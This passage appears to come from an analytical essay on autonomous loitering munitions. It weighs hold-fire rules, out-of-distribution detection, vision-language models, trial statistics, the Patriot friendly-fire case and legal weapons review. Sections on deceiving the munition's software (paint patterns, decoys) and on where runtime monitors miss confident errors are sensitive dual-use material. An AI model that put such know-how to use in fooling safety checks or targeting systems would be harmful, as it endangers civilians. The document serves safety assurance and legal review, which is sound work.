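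Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how reliably an autonomous weapon must recognize surrender: how well soldiers actually do in the field, how well they would do if they made every reasonable effort, and near-perfection. He does not choose among them, but argues that surrendered soldiers should be owed no less when the attacker sends a machine.

### Particular uses and human soldiers

One reply to the whole argument from unforeseeable situations is that the law governs particular uses of a weapon, so nobody has to list every lawful situation. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that an anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes heavy construction vehicles for tanks may be unlawful to use near a building site, but that this is little reason to think it unlawful where there are no such vehicles.

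According to the article, telling a tank from a civilian object in a war between regular armies is mostly a matter of recognising objects. Civil wars are harder because fighters may not wear uniforms and civilians may carry guns to protect themselves. The article argues that human soldiers in civil wars often have to wait until somebody does something hostile, and that a machine could do the same. Software could check whether a person is armed and whether the weapon is pointing at friendly troops or legally protected people. It would treat lookouts and people with phones as civilians unless there was conclusive evidence against them.

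This reduces the first two difficulties considerably. A quiet stretch of road over two hours has far fewer possible scenes than a whole war, and treating doubtful people as civilians avoids many judgements about purpose. It helps less with the enemy's reactions, which can change what happens on the road after the planners have studied it. The planners also have to be right about which use is narrow. The soldiers in Afghanistan who mistook girls cutting grass for armed men could have described their situation quite narrowly, as a field from which fighters had attacked before.

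Trabucco and Heller use that incident to support the other reply, that autonomous weapons should be compared with human soldiers. The soldiers inferred hostile intent from the earlier attacks. They mistook the girls for men because the girls were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. They killed one person and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

Psychologists can partly explain such mistakes. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear impair soldiers' performance, and soldiers tend to identify an unknown vehicle as the enemy's because they expect to meet the enemy. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding one too. Trabucco and Heller also report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley and Abrams armoured vehicles that US forces lost in the 1991 Gulf War. Machines do not get frightened or tired,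 and carrying a gun does not make them more likely to detect guns.

The evidence about soldiers is persuasive, but there is little good evidence about machines. Trabucco and Heller describe their comparison of the two as impressionistic and call for research that would break each legal principle into specific tasks and measure how well people and machines perform them, now and as technology improves. They cite, as one example of machine ability, a security system that can identify the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. But the system examines people as they pass through a doorway or turnstile, which is much easier than observing them from the air across a dusty road.

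An expected-scene check can also reintroduce a human bias. If planners expect armed men in a field and write that into the scene, the munition may keep treating whoever is there as expected. Machines' mistakes may also be more uniform than soldiers' mistakes. A hundred munitions with the same software and hold-fire rule may well all misread an unfamiliar situation in the same way, which a hundred soldiers probably would not. A fair comparison would therefore look at how mistakes cluster as well as how often they happen on average.

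Limiting machines to clear categories of target would not guarantee compliance with the principle of distinction, because a target can belong to a clear category even when the people inside it have stopped fighting. Trabucco and Heller propose this limit where machines fall short. They would allow attacks only on categories that are "without question, targetable", and they think this would essentially guarantee compliance. But a tank is about as clear a category of target as there is, and the crew of a particular tank may be surrendering.

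### The claim that holding fire is always safe

Supporters of a strict hold-fire rule have a better answer, which is to concede that their list is incomplete but say that the gaps don't matter. If the munition strikes only when it observes the expected scene, anything unforeseen, like the queue at the water tanker, will just make it hold fire.

This is right for many situations, and it is the main reason to prefer strict conditions to a list of exceptions. But it fails when an unforeseen situation looks the same as the expected scene. As with the two covered trucks, different situations can produce the same sensor data, so the rule is safe only if every situation that matches the expected scene is lawful, including the ones nobody thought of.

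Suppose an earlier battle has left a knocked-out tank on the road. The sun has warmed its hull, and two boys have climbed inside to strip out the wiring. The planners expected a tank, an empty road and nobody outside a vehicle, and the scene matches. The munition strikes and kills the boys. The tank may no longer be a military objective, since destroying a wreck may bring no definite advantage. A stricter limit on people near the tank would not prevent this, because the boys are out of sight.

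Having the munition refer uncertain cases to a person would not help either, because it would not classify the wreck as uncertain. Sparrow makes a similar argument about surrender. Unless the weapon must consult a person before every attack, referral does nothing about surrenders that it wrongly fails to recognise.

Holding fire can also leave people undefended. If an active protection system holds fire because an incoming missile has an unfamiliar shape, the missile hits the vehicle. If a similar system protects a town from rockets, an unnecessary hold may kill the civilians the rule is meant to spare. A hold by the munition over the road can also leave civilians undefended if the tank is shelling a village. And if that munition holds fire without good reason and the commander uses artillery instead, more civilians could die than the strike would have killed. A default of holding fire suits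 a munition that hunts tanks in a desert much better than it suits a weapon that has to stop a missile within seconds.

The remaining weakness is that users may loosen the rule. This is a prediction, not a finding, but they would have an obvious reason to do so. At the middle setting in the earlier example with 1,000 encounters, the munition held fire 235 times, and 190 of those holds, or about 81 per cent, were unneeded. Users would see many tanks escape but would rarely learn that a particular hold had saved a busload of people.

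Users could weaken the check without switching it off. After the munition holds fire for an old wreck beside the road, somebody may add "stationary vehicles on the verge" to the permitted objects. That is sensible for the wreck, but it also covers a minibus that has broken down with its passengers still inside. Each hold that users regard as a mistake can lead to another exception, until a once-strict rule permits strikes in scenes that nobody has properly considered. A reviewer who approves the original rule because it fails safely has not approved these later versions, so the approval should require a fresh review before anyone adds a permitted object.

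### Models that interpret scenes without a list

Much of this argument dates from a time when engineers had to choose in advance what their software could recognise. Newer vision-language models take in images and answer questions about them in ordinary words. Such a model may describe villagers queueing at a water tanker even though nobody has listed water queues, and it may also recognise that people queueing for water are usually civilians. This makes the problem of combinations much easier, and it helps with the donkey cart that an older recognition program would have ignored.

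Suchman wrote in a footnote that machine learning would not solve the problem, because learning programs still depend on data in specified formats and cannot take in open-ended input. This argument is less convincing now that models accept ordinary pictures and text. But people still decide what a model learns from and which of its answers count as correct, so part of the problem now arises in training and testing.

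*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well language models apply the law without a list of permitted scenes. The researchers gave nine models 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names and places removed. Some involved human shields, cultural sites or military targets beside protected buildings. The researchers measured the share of legal constraints that each model's recommendations met. The leading closed-source models maintained what the researchers call functional compliance, but violation rates approached 70 per cent among small models meant for portable hardware.

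The leading models' results are hard to reconcile with the view that machines cannot apply the law of war at all, and models released since then may well do better. But a munition usually carries a small computer and sees only part of what is happening. Li and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when they compressed the models to use less memory and when they removed information from the scenarios. The models did better when they set out their reasoning before answering. The scenarios were also written in words, so somebody had already worked out who was present and what they were doing, which a munition would have to work out from its sensors.

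The benchmark is also a list, made up of 136 situations that people thought of. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario, and their view of the law determined what counted as compliant. That is probably as good a standard as anyone could get for those scenarios, but a high score is only indirect evidence of how a model would handle a situation nobody thought of. The experts' task is also harder where the law sets no numerical limit. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats a model's adherence to the core rules on targeting and its tolerance of civilian harm as separate research questions. A model trained to tolerate a certain amount of harm has a built-in limit, even if nobody wrote it down.

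A model can also recognise things well but fail to decline when it should, and a hold-fire rule depends most on that ability to decline. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) tested five openly available vision-language models on battlefield first aid. The model that recognised the most treatments got 85 per cent right, but it declined to answer in only 26 per cent of the cases where it should have. Another recognised 74 per cent and declined correctly 93 per cent of the time. These were fairly small models doing a medical task, so the results are weak evidence about targeting. But an engineer who chose a model for a scene check by recognition score alone would have picked the one that was worst at declining.

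The same researchers swapped in pictures of a different treatment from the one in the question. Four of the models then gave the original answer less often than the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, as they would if they were relying on the pictures. The fifth still gave it 33 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was relying partly on something else, such as the wording. A similar fault would be dangerous in an expected-scene check. If planners tell a model to expect an empty road, it might report one without relying enough on the camera.

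A lawyer can object to an entry on a list, but a rule learned by a model is much harder to inspect. The ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if the way it works prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do. It is especially concerned about systems that keep learning after an attack has begun. A state that replaced its list with a model would have to answer the ICRC's objection, probably by freezing the model before launch and gathering extensive evidence of how it behaves.

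Planners could instead keep the list and let the model only block attacks. The munition would strike if the listed conditions were met and the model flagged no problem, so in any given encounter, adding the model could only turn a strike into a hold. The model might detect that the knocked-out tank has lost a track and that its hatch is open, and infer that no crew is using it. It would also hold fire needlessly in some lawful cases, which would give users another reason to loosen the rule.

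## Testing whether the weapon notices a change

A reviewer needs evidence of how often the munition would detect a change on the road, whether planners rely on a list, a learned model or both. Some of that evidence comes from published research, mostly civilian, on how software handles unfamiliar inputs. The rest has to come from trials of the munition itself, and showing that failures are rare takes a great many trials.

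### A score, a threshold and an alarm

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each new image is compared with a reference set, usually the recognition software's training images. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and a munition could respond by holding fire.

The simplest score is the software's confidence in its most likely label. If the software rates an object as 97 per cent likely to be a tank, 2 per cent a lorry and 1 per cent a bus, the detector treats the image as familiar because the top figure is high. If the ratings were 40, 35 and 25 per cent, it would treat the image as unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that this crude method still competes with much more elaborate ones.

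Another method measures distance. A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers before it names an object, and images it processes in a similar way get similar lists. The detector finds the reference image whose list is closest to the new image's list and uses the distance between the two lists as the score. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used this method at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of the reference images lay beyond it.

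A threshold set in this way fixes how often the detector flags familiar images, but testers have to measure separately how many unfamiliar images it catches. The false-alarm rate per attack can also be much higher than the rate per image. If a munition checked 100 independent images on its approach, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image would produce at least one alarm in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, of approaches. Successive images of one road are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but only tests over whole flights could show how much lower.

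### New appearances and new kinds of object

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar image, using the example of a program that has learned to recognise dogs and cats. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background looks unlike the training pictures, but "dog" is still the correct label. Engineers call this change in appearance a covariate shift. The mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right label for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. A fox looks rather like a dog, but the program has no correct label for it. Engineers call the arrival of a new kind of object a semantic shift.

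A tank covered in mud has changed only in appearance, so the munition's software should still recognise it. If the training images included no donkey carts, a donkey cart is a new kind of object and should raise an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes the same point about driverless cars, which may need to handle a blurred road sign differently from one they have never encountered.

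Training a network to flag new kinds of object can make it worse at recognising known objects that look different. Engineers sometimes do this by showing the network odd images during training and teaching it to give them low confidence scores. When Li and colleagues tried this, the network got better at flagging most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on known objects whose appearance had changed fell by more than 10 per cent. A munition trained this way might fail to recognise more muddy tanks, even though it is better at flagging donkey carts as unfamiliar.

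The bus beside the tank fits neither description well, because only their combination is new. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) counts unusual interactions between objects as a semantic shift, but a detector that scores each object separately will miss them. Out-of-distribution detection can still support a scene check, for example by warning that dust has made the software unreliable.

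### Error rates on radar images and photographs

Rainey and colleagues worked with radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Real radar images are difficult and expensive to collect, so they trained their networks on simulated ones with heavy random noise added. They trained 50 versions of the network, which differed only in their random starting values, and examined four closely. The table gives the range across those four.

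| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Accuracy in naming the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same noise | 1.3–1.6% | High |
| Simulated images without noise | 48–92% | High |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 16–32% | Lower |
| Real radar images from a much higher angle | 82–96% | Lower |
| Photographs of small objects, and pure noise | 100% | No correct answer exists |

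The detector flagged every photograph and every image of pure noise, which were the easiest cases. But it also flagged about half or more of the clean simulated images, which the networks classified well, and far fewer of the real ones, which they classified less well. On the images from the higher angle, the network with the most alarms was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection can't replace measuring accuracy. In a munition, a detector like this would make it hold fire on many images that the software handles well. The study used small pictures of single vehicles, and only 114 images came from the higher angle, so the exact percentages probably won't hold elsewhere.

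A scene check also has to find objects in a wide view before it can judge them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object they find in a photograph and name it. The researchers trained some detectors on everyday categories such as dogs, horses and sofas, and others on driving scenes. They assembled 7,767 photographs of objects outside these categories and sorted them by how much the objects resembled the familiar ones.

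The programs, combined with various scoring methods, correctly identified about 14 per cent of the unknown objects that most resembled familiar ones, such as foxes and zebras. For the least similar objects, the figure was between 3 and 9 per cent. They mostly ignored the rest. The scoring methods can rate only objects that the program has already put in a box, so they cannot raise an alarm about an object it has missed.

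Montoya and colleagues also found that an older benchmark had hidden this problem, because its usual measures left out images in which a program produced no boxes. In one of its photo sets, a program trained on driving scenes produced no boxes in 59 per cent of the images. A manufacturer could therefore report an excellent score on such a test for a munition that overlooks most unfamiliar objects. Reviewers should ask what share of all the unlisted objects in the test scenes the munition found, including those for which it produced no output.

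Li and colleagues tested fourteen image classifiers, which label a whole picture and so don't have to find the object first. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the confidence-based detectors also accepted, on average, over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. This happens because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own categories. The researchers trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A distance-based detector that used its features flagged dogs barely better than chance.

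One remedy is to add a category for "anything else", but somebody has to choose the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "anything else", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Larger models do better. In one experiment that Hodge and colleagues describe, a model trained on both pictures and text separated familiar images from similar-looking unfamiliar ones with over 90 per cent accuracy. However, the experimenters had given it the names of the unfamiliar categories. Such names would help with a donkey cart that planners forgot to put on the list but engineers thought to name, and much less with something nobody had named.

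### Confident mistakes on familiar scenes

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some errors, because software also makes mistakes on familiar ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that classifiers often get some of their own training examples wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong answers it stops. In their experiments, tests that measured only the detection of unfamiliar images did not identify the monitor best at catching errors.

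Confident mistakes are the hardest to catch. If the munition's software labels a farm trailer under a tarpaulin as a rock with 99 per cent confidence, a confidence-based detector raises no alarm. A distance-based detector also misses the mistake if the network's list of numbers for the trailer closely matches its lists for rocks. The scene check then receives a report of an empty verge, which matches what the planners expected.

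Aviation engineers have started to separate these problems. Dario and colleagues sort the monitors for a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands into three types. The first checks whether conditions are within the system's design limits, such as a minimum visibility. The second checks whether the image resembles the training data. The third checks for signs, inside the network or in its output, that a particular answer is wrong.

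*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a way to catch some mistakes that a network makes with high confidence. Engineers first identify the internal features the network relies on when it gives a good answer. If those features are missing in flight, the system discards the answer, however high the confidence. For a munition, this might mean rejecting the label "tank" unless the network has registered features that correspond to tracks and a turret. The method seems harder to apply to the statement "nobody is near the tank", because an absence has no features of its own to check for. Much of what planners want a scene check to confirm is this kind of absence.

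### A fighter aircraft misread as a missile

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Because this was friendly fire, the law on protecting civilians was not at issue, but the incident shows how a weapon can get a situation wrong even when the correct information is available.

In CNA's account, two F/A-18Cs were flying south after bombing Baghdad. An E-3C early-warning aircraft was tracking them and had reported them as friendly. The Patriot system was also tracking them, but it did not connect its tracks with the E-3C's, so it listed the jets as unknown. It then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending. The operator ordered the firing units into operate mode, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later.

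The operators knew they were protecting advancing troops from threatened chemical attacks, so they expected a missile. They had access to information that identified the aircraft as friendly, but the operator who gave the order had not been monitoring it and did not examine the track first. CNA attributes this partly to training and doctrine that placed little emphasis on such checks. Planners had also not set up return-to-base corridors, which would have shown where to expect friendly aircraft.

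An expected scene could have included those corridors, or at least the return of American aircraft from Baghdad. A hold-fire rule could have blocked any launch at a track that coincided with a friendly one. The E-3C's report would then have contradicted the missile classification and stopped the launch, or at least prompted someone to check the classification.

But that would have worked only if the check had received the E-3C's data and matched it to the Patriot's own track, the step that failed on the day. A check that relied on the Patriot's classification would have found an incoming missile, as expected, and allowed the launch. Out-of-distribution detection might not have helped, because aircraft and missiles are both familiar to an air-defence system. A scene check therefore needs at least one source of information that bypasses the software being checked. For the munition over the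 road, this could be a separate sensor or a report from someone who can see the road.

### From civilian tests to war

Poor results in civilian tests are much stronger evidence about performance in war than good results are. A program that overlooks most unfamiliar objects in clear photographs is unlikely to do better through dust, from the air, against people who are hiding. The desert road may be easier than a city street in one respect, because it is far emptier and an object on bare sand is easier to find.

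Hodge and colleagues report that civilian developers lack examples of rare and dangerous situations because these are costly or unsafe to record, and the shortage is worse in war. An army can photograph its own tanks on a training ground, but it will have few images of an enemy's newest vehicle and fewer still of real crews surrendering. Simulation fills part of the gap. When Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar images without added noise, the networks correctly identified 11 to 26 per cent of the real vehicles, compared with the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten types. Adding noise raised the figure to between 73 and 92 per cent. However, the researchers used real images to choose the amount of noise, which an army couldn't do for a vehicle it has never recorded.

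War also changes the places and people that the software learned to recognise. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), which argues for tighter regulation, gives the examples of new uniforms and surroundings that change during a conflict. The paper has no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. A road lined with houses in the training images may be lined with rubble a year later, and people may be living in the rubble.

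Random trials can miss weaknesses that an enemy could use to deceive the munition, because they measure how often it fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Suppose a certain pattern of paint causes the software to classify a vehicle as bare ground, and only one vehicle in 100,000 has such a pattern by chance. Ordinary trials will almost certainly never include such a vehicle, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every lorry.

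The enemy's aims also affect which errors the munition makes. A tank crew benefits when the munition holds fire, so most deception would probably make it hold fire unnecessarily. But a dummy tank beside an inhabited house could draw a strike that kills the people inside, and camouflage netting over a fuel truck also hides any civilians working under it. CNA records that Iraqi forces in 2003 placed equipment in protected sites and misused symbols such as the Red Crescent, and testers can imitate these practices.

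In a useful deception test, a skilled team tries to fool the munition. The team should include people who know how the software works, since an enemy may capture a munition and study it. The result is a record of what the team tried, what worked, and how much time, material and inside knowledge each success required, rather than a failure rate. If three people with a tarpaulin and some paint fooled the munition in an afternoon, an enemy could probably do the same.

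### The number of trials needed

Suppose testers stage a change near a tank, the munition correctly holds fire, and they repeat this *n* times without a single missed change. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the 95 per cent upper bound, which is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

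(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the logarithm of the left side is about −*np*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is under 1 per cent. They need 3,000 clean trials to say with the same confidence that it is under 0.1 per cent.

If the weapon misses one change in *n* trials, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, which is about 1.6 per cent for 300 trials. The testers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring the bound back under 1 per cent.

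A trial counts towards this total only if the scene contains a change that ought to stop the attack. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of the 1,000 encounters included such a change. If testers flew the munition over ordinary roads and recorded 300 encounters in similar conditions, about 15 would count. If the munition missed none of those changes, testers could conclude only that its miss rate was under about 18 per cent, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 300 encounters without an unlawful strike.

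The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred images from ten flights are much closer to ten trials than to 300 if the light, the bus and the dust were the same throughout each flight. Ten trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is under about 26 per cent. If engineers correct the software after each failure and repeat the same trials until it passes them all, the final record mostly shows that they have corrected those failures. To measure how well the software now works, they need new trials that nobody used during the corrections.

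An overall test result can hide a weakness in detecting one kind of change. Suppose testers divide 300 trials equally among ten kinds, such as buses, people on foot and surrendering crews, so that each kind gets 30. If the weapon notices the surrendering crew in all 30 of those trials, the testers can conclude only that its miss rate for surrendering crews is below about 10 per cent, a limit few reviewers would accept. To bring that limit down to 1 per cent for every kind, the testers need about 3,000 trials in all.

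For very rare failures, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a requirement that a driverless vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this directly would take about three million hours without an accident, or some 340 years for one vehicle. The paper points out that gathering enough real-world data would mean fielding unverified systems for a long time. Engineers instead set reliability targets for each part of the system and test the parts. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing how the parts fail together. In the Patriot case, the failure lay in the connection between two sources of information that were each tracking the aircraft.

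### Changes that the testers did not foresee

The upper bound applies only to the population of scenes from which the trials came. If testers choose their scenes from a list of ten foreseen changes, even 3,000 clean trials say almost nothing about an eleventh. To put this in numbers, let *u* be the share of real changes that belong to no foreseen kind. The overall miss rate is then

(1 − *u*) × (miss rate for foreseen changes) + *u* × (miss rate for unforeseen changes)

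Suppose the munition misses 0.1 per cent of foreseen changes and all unforeseen ones, which make up 2 per cent of real changes. The overall miss rate is about 2.1 per cent, or 21 times the rate measured in the tests. Running ten times as many trials with the same foreseen changes would leave the overall rate almost the same, because nearly all the misses come from unforeseen changes.

The test results include neither *u* nor the miss rate for unforeseen changes. Leahy and colleagues rule out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify an autonomous system.

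Testers can still roughly estimate *u*. Suppose observers record 1,000 changes on similar roads and sort them into kinds, and 20 of those kinds occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next change will be of a new kind at about 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. The method assumes that the next change comes from the same source as the others, so it fails if an offensive starts or the enemy adapts. The estimate also depends on how finely the observers divide the changes into kinds.

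A team that has never seen the planners' list can also invent test scenes. If 12 of the team's 50 scenes contain something that the list leaves out, the list is probably far from complete, even if the munition holds fire in all 50. The team can only invent scenes that its members can foresee, so it helps to include people who know the area. Somebody who grew up beside the road, for example, would probably think of a wedding procession that an engineer might miss.

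### What a legal review should ask for

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, but it does not specify how to test them or how reliable they must be. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, suggests that states should field such weapons only once they can validate that the weapons will comply with the law about as reliably as human soldiers, or better. This is a reasonable aim, but nobody has a good measurement of how reliably soldiers notice a bus or a surrender under comparable conditions. A state that relies on this standard would have to test people in the same staged scenes as the munition.

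Corn also shows why a review must consider the conditions of use as well as the machine. Neither the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, nor an anti-personnel mine can tell a civilian from a soldier, but the Phalanx rarely needs to at sea. The reviewer should therefore first ask for a precise account of the conditions in which testers tried the weapon, to compare them with the conditions in which the army intends to use it.

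For a scene check, that account should give the sensor, height, light, weather, ground, kind of change, number of independent trials and number of errors of each type. "Ninety-nine per cent accurate" is nearly useless by comparison, and Hodge and colleagues warn that failing 1 per cent of the time can still lead to serious hazards. They recommend that developers set measurable targets for both false alarms and correct detections before they start. An entry might read "daylight, dry sand, bus 5 to 50 metres from the tank, 400 trials, two missed". From this, a reviewer can tell that the measured miss rate is 0.5 per cent, that the trials support a rate under about 1.6 per cent, and that nobody tested the munition at dusk.

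The review file should describe every known failure, with the images and the best available explanation. If the munition fails to detect people who are lying down, the state can correct the fault and test again with new scenes, or it can forbid the munition's use wherever people might be lying near a target. An unexplained failure deserves more caution than its frequency alone would justify, because nobody knows which other scenes would cause it. A file that lists no failures is also suspect, because the trials may have been too easy.

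To assess how well the munition resists deception, the reviewer needs the results of the attempts to fool it, including the successful ones. Manufacturers will reasonably want to keep these results secret because an enemy could use them, so the reviewer needs clearance to read them. The tests also need repeating during a war, as the enemy's methods change.

After a software change, the army has a different weapon from the one tested in earlier trials. Retraining a network can improve its average accuracy but make it worse at recognising one kind of object, such as people on foot. Repeating the old trials will catch some of these losses, but the reviewer should also require new scenes, because engineers may have used the old ones in the retraining. A change to a threshold, a camera or the way the munition receives outside reports can matter just as much. CNA expects traditional test methods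 to be unsuitable for software that keeps learning, which is another reason to freeze it. If the state freezes the software before testing, the reviewer can also confirm that the munition carries the version that passed.

A review can also go out of date even if the software stays the same. Leahy and colleagues want autonomous systems to detect when their surroundings differ enough from the tested ones to weaken the original verification, and to warn their users. Until munitions can do this reliably, people have to watch for such changes, and an approval could carry an expiry date. CNA suggests starting with easier missions and environments and learning from them before moving to harder ones. Under that approach, approval for an empty desert road would not extend to a road through farmland until the state had tested the munition there, with tractors, irrigation pipes and people working in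 the fields.

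## Deciding what happens after the weapon holds fire

Even a munition that passes every trial will sometimes hold fire over the road, so planners have to decide before launch what it does next. It can ask a person, wait and look again, give up the attack, or make itself harmless. Suppose a bus stops beside the tank 80 minutes into the two-hour search, and the munition detects it and holds fire. The passengers are safe for the moment, but an armed weapon is circling above them and using up its fuel.

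### Asking a person

The munition can send a picture of the bus and the tank to an operator, who keeps the hold in place, calls off the attack or lets it go ahead. This requires a link that carries pictures to the operator and orders back to the munition, an operator on duty with the authority to decide, and enough time for them to examine the picture properly.

The munition's link to its operator is the weak point, because jamming or a ridge may block its request for a decision. Planners therefore have to decide what the munition does when it gets no reply. It should continue to hold fire. A rule that lets it strike unless an operator objects within 30 seconds would also let it strike when jamming prevents the operator from objecting.

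Delay can also cause an operator to approve an attack on an empty road and hit a bus that was well outside the frame. A bus at 60 km/h travels 500 metres if 30 seconds pass between the picture and the strike. An approval should cover only the difference the operator has seen, and it should expire quickly. The munition should also repeat the whole check just before it strikes.

The operator sees only what the camera records. If the passengers have climbed out and are sitting in the shade on the far side of the bus, the operator will miss them just as the software did. A report from someone who can see the road would help more than a second look at the same picture.

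### Waiting and looking again

Waiting works well in the bus example, because buses usually drive on. The weapon needs enough fuel and time to wait, and the tank has to stay within the search area. If the bus leaves after ten minutes, the army has lost very little.

If one clear look is enough to trigger a strike, each extra look adds another chance of missing a bus that is still there. Suppose a check misses a stationary bus in 10 per cent of looks, and the errors are independent. A munition that looks once a minute for ten minutes then has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, chance of striking with the bus still there, compared with 10 per cent for a single look.

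Requiring three clear looks in a row lowers the chance to about 0.7 per cent on the same assumptions. But glare or dust that spoils one look will probably spoil the next two. It would be safer to keep holding fire until the munition has tracked the bus out of blast range.

Even then the road may not be clear, because the bus may have let people off. People who hear a munition overhead may also run for the nearest cover, which on an empty road could be the tank. The new check therefore has to cover the whole scene, not only the object that caused the hold.

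Waiting must not extend the search either. The planners assessed the risk to civilians only over a two-hour period, so nobody has assessed the risk if the munition is still waiting after that.

### Giving up the attack

A munition that abandons an attack needs a place to come down and enough fuel to reach it. Some loitering munitions can fly back and land, while others can only come down in an area that planners chose beforehand. If the munition can fly for two hours and that area is 20 minutes away, it has to leave after 100 minutes. If a bus arrives at 80 minutes, the munition can wait for only 20 of its remaining 40 minutes.

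The chosen area can change just as the road can. Herders may have set up camp there since planners surveyed it last week, so the area needs its own expected scene, and planners need an alternative area. A munition that flies home armed also has to pass its own side's air defences, which can misidentify a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot incident showed.

The tank escapes, and the commander may send something else after it. If the munition had no link, the commander knows only that no explosion followed. An artillery crew that fires at the tank ten minutes later could kill the passengers who survived because the munition held fire. Whoever plans the next attack should therefore treat an unexplained failure to strike as a possible sign of civilians, and check the road again.

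### Making the weapon harmless

The ICRC holds that users must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. A weapon that does not allow this must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it. It should stop working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose its users launched it for.

These terms come from the 1996 protocol on mines. Self-destruction means that the munition blows itself up, and self-neutralisation means that a built-in device makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation means that a part it cannot work without, such as a battery, runs out for good. Of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, no more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With self-deactivation as a backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.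 States have agreed no such limits for loitering munitions, which would need to become harmless within hours.

All of these mechanisms can hurt the people on the bus. A munition that blows itself up overhead may hit them with fragments, and one that switches off may fall on them. If it lands intact, its explosive remains dangerous to a child or a scrap collector even though its fuse no longer works. So neutralisation also needs a safe place, and it works better as a last resort at the end of a flight than as an immediate response to a hold.

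A sensible sequence would be for the weapon to wait while tracking the bus, then, if the link works, query an operator. It would leave when its fuel reaches the reserve, and neutralise itself if it cannot reach the safe area. No failure in this sequence, such as a lost link or an empty tank, leads to a strike.

### American policy on stopping or asking

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 version), already requires something similar. Testing must show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time, an area, and other environmental and operational limits that fit the intentions of the commander and operators. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

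The directive does not mention expected scenes, so whether it protects the bus depends on the limits the commander has set. If one limit is "no other vehicle within 50 metres of the tank", the munition has to stop or get operator input when the bus pulls up. It is less clear what happens when the bus drives away. On a strict reading, the munition needs operator input before it may strike, because it has already left the commander's limits once. On a looser reading, it may continue alone because it is back within them. A commander who wants the strict reading to apply should put that in writing.

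A directive is policy that the department can revise, so a reviewer has to confirm which text is in force on the day of the review. Some senators want firmer rules. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Schiff introduced, would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons by statute. It went to the Committee on Armed Services.

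### Matching human control to the situation

Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a more general scheme in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They think no single level of human control suits every weapon, and suggest rules of the form "if the weapon, its mission and its surroundings have these properties, then people must have at least this much control". At the highest level, a person studies and chooses each target. At the next, a person must approve the machine's choice, and below that, a person has only a short time to veto it. At the lowest level, no person is involved.

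At every level, people should prevent a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, be accountable for what happens, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions about people's lives. The strictest levels apply by default because nobody can be sure how these weapons will behave. States can make exceptions only by international agreement.

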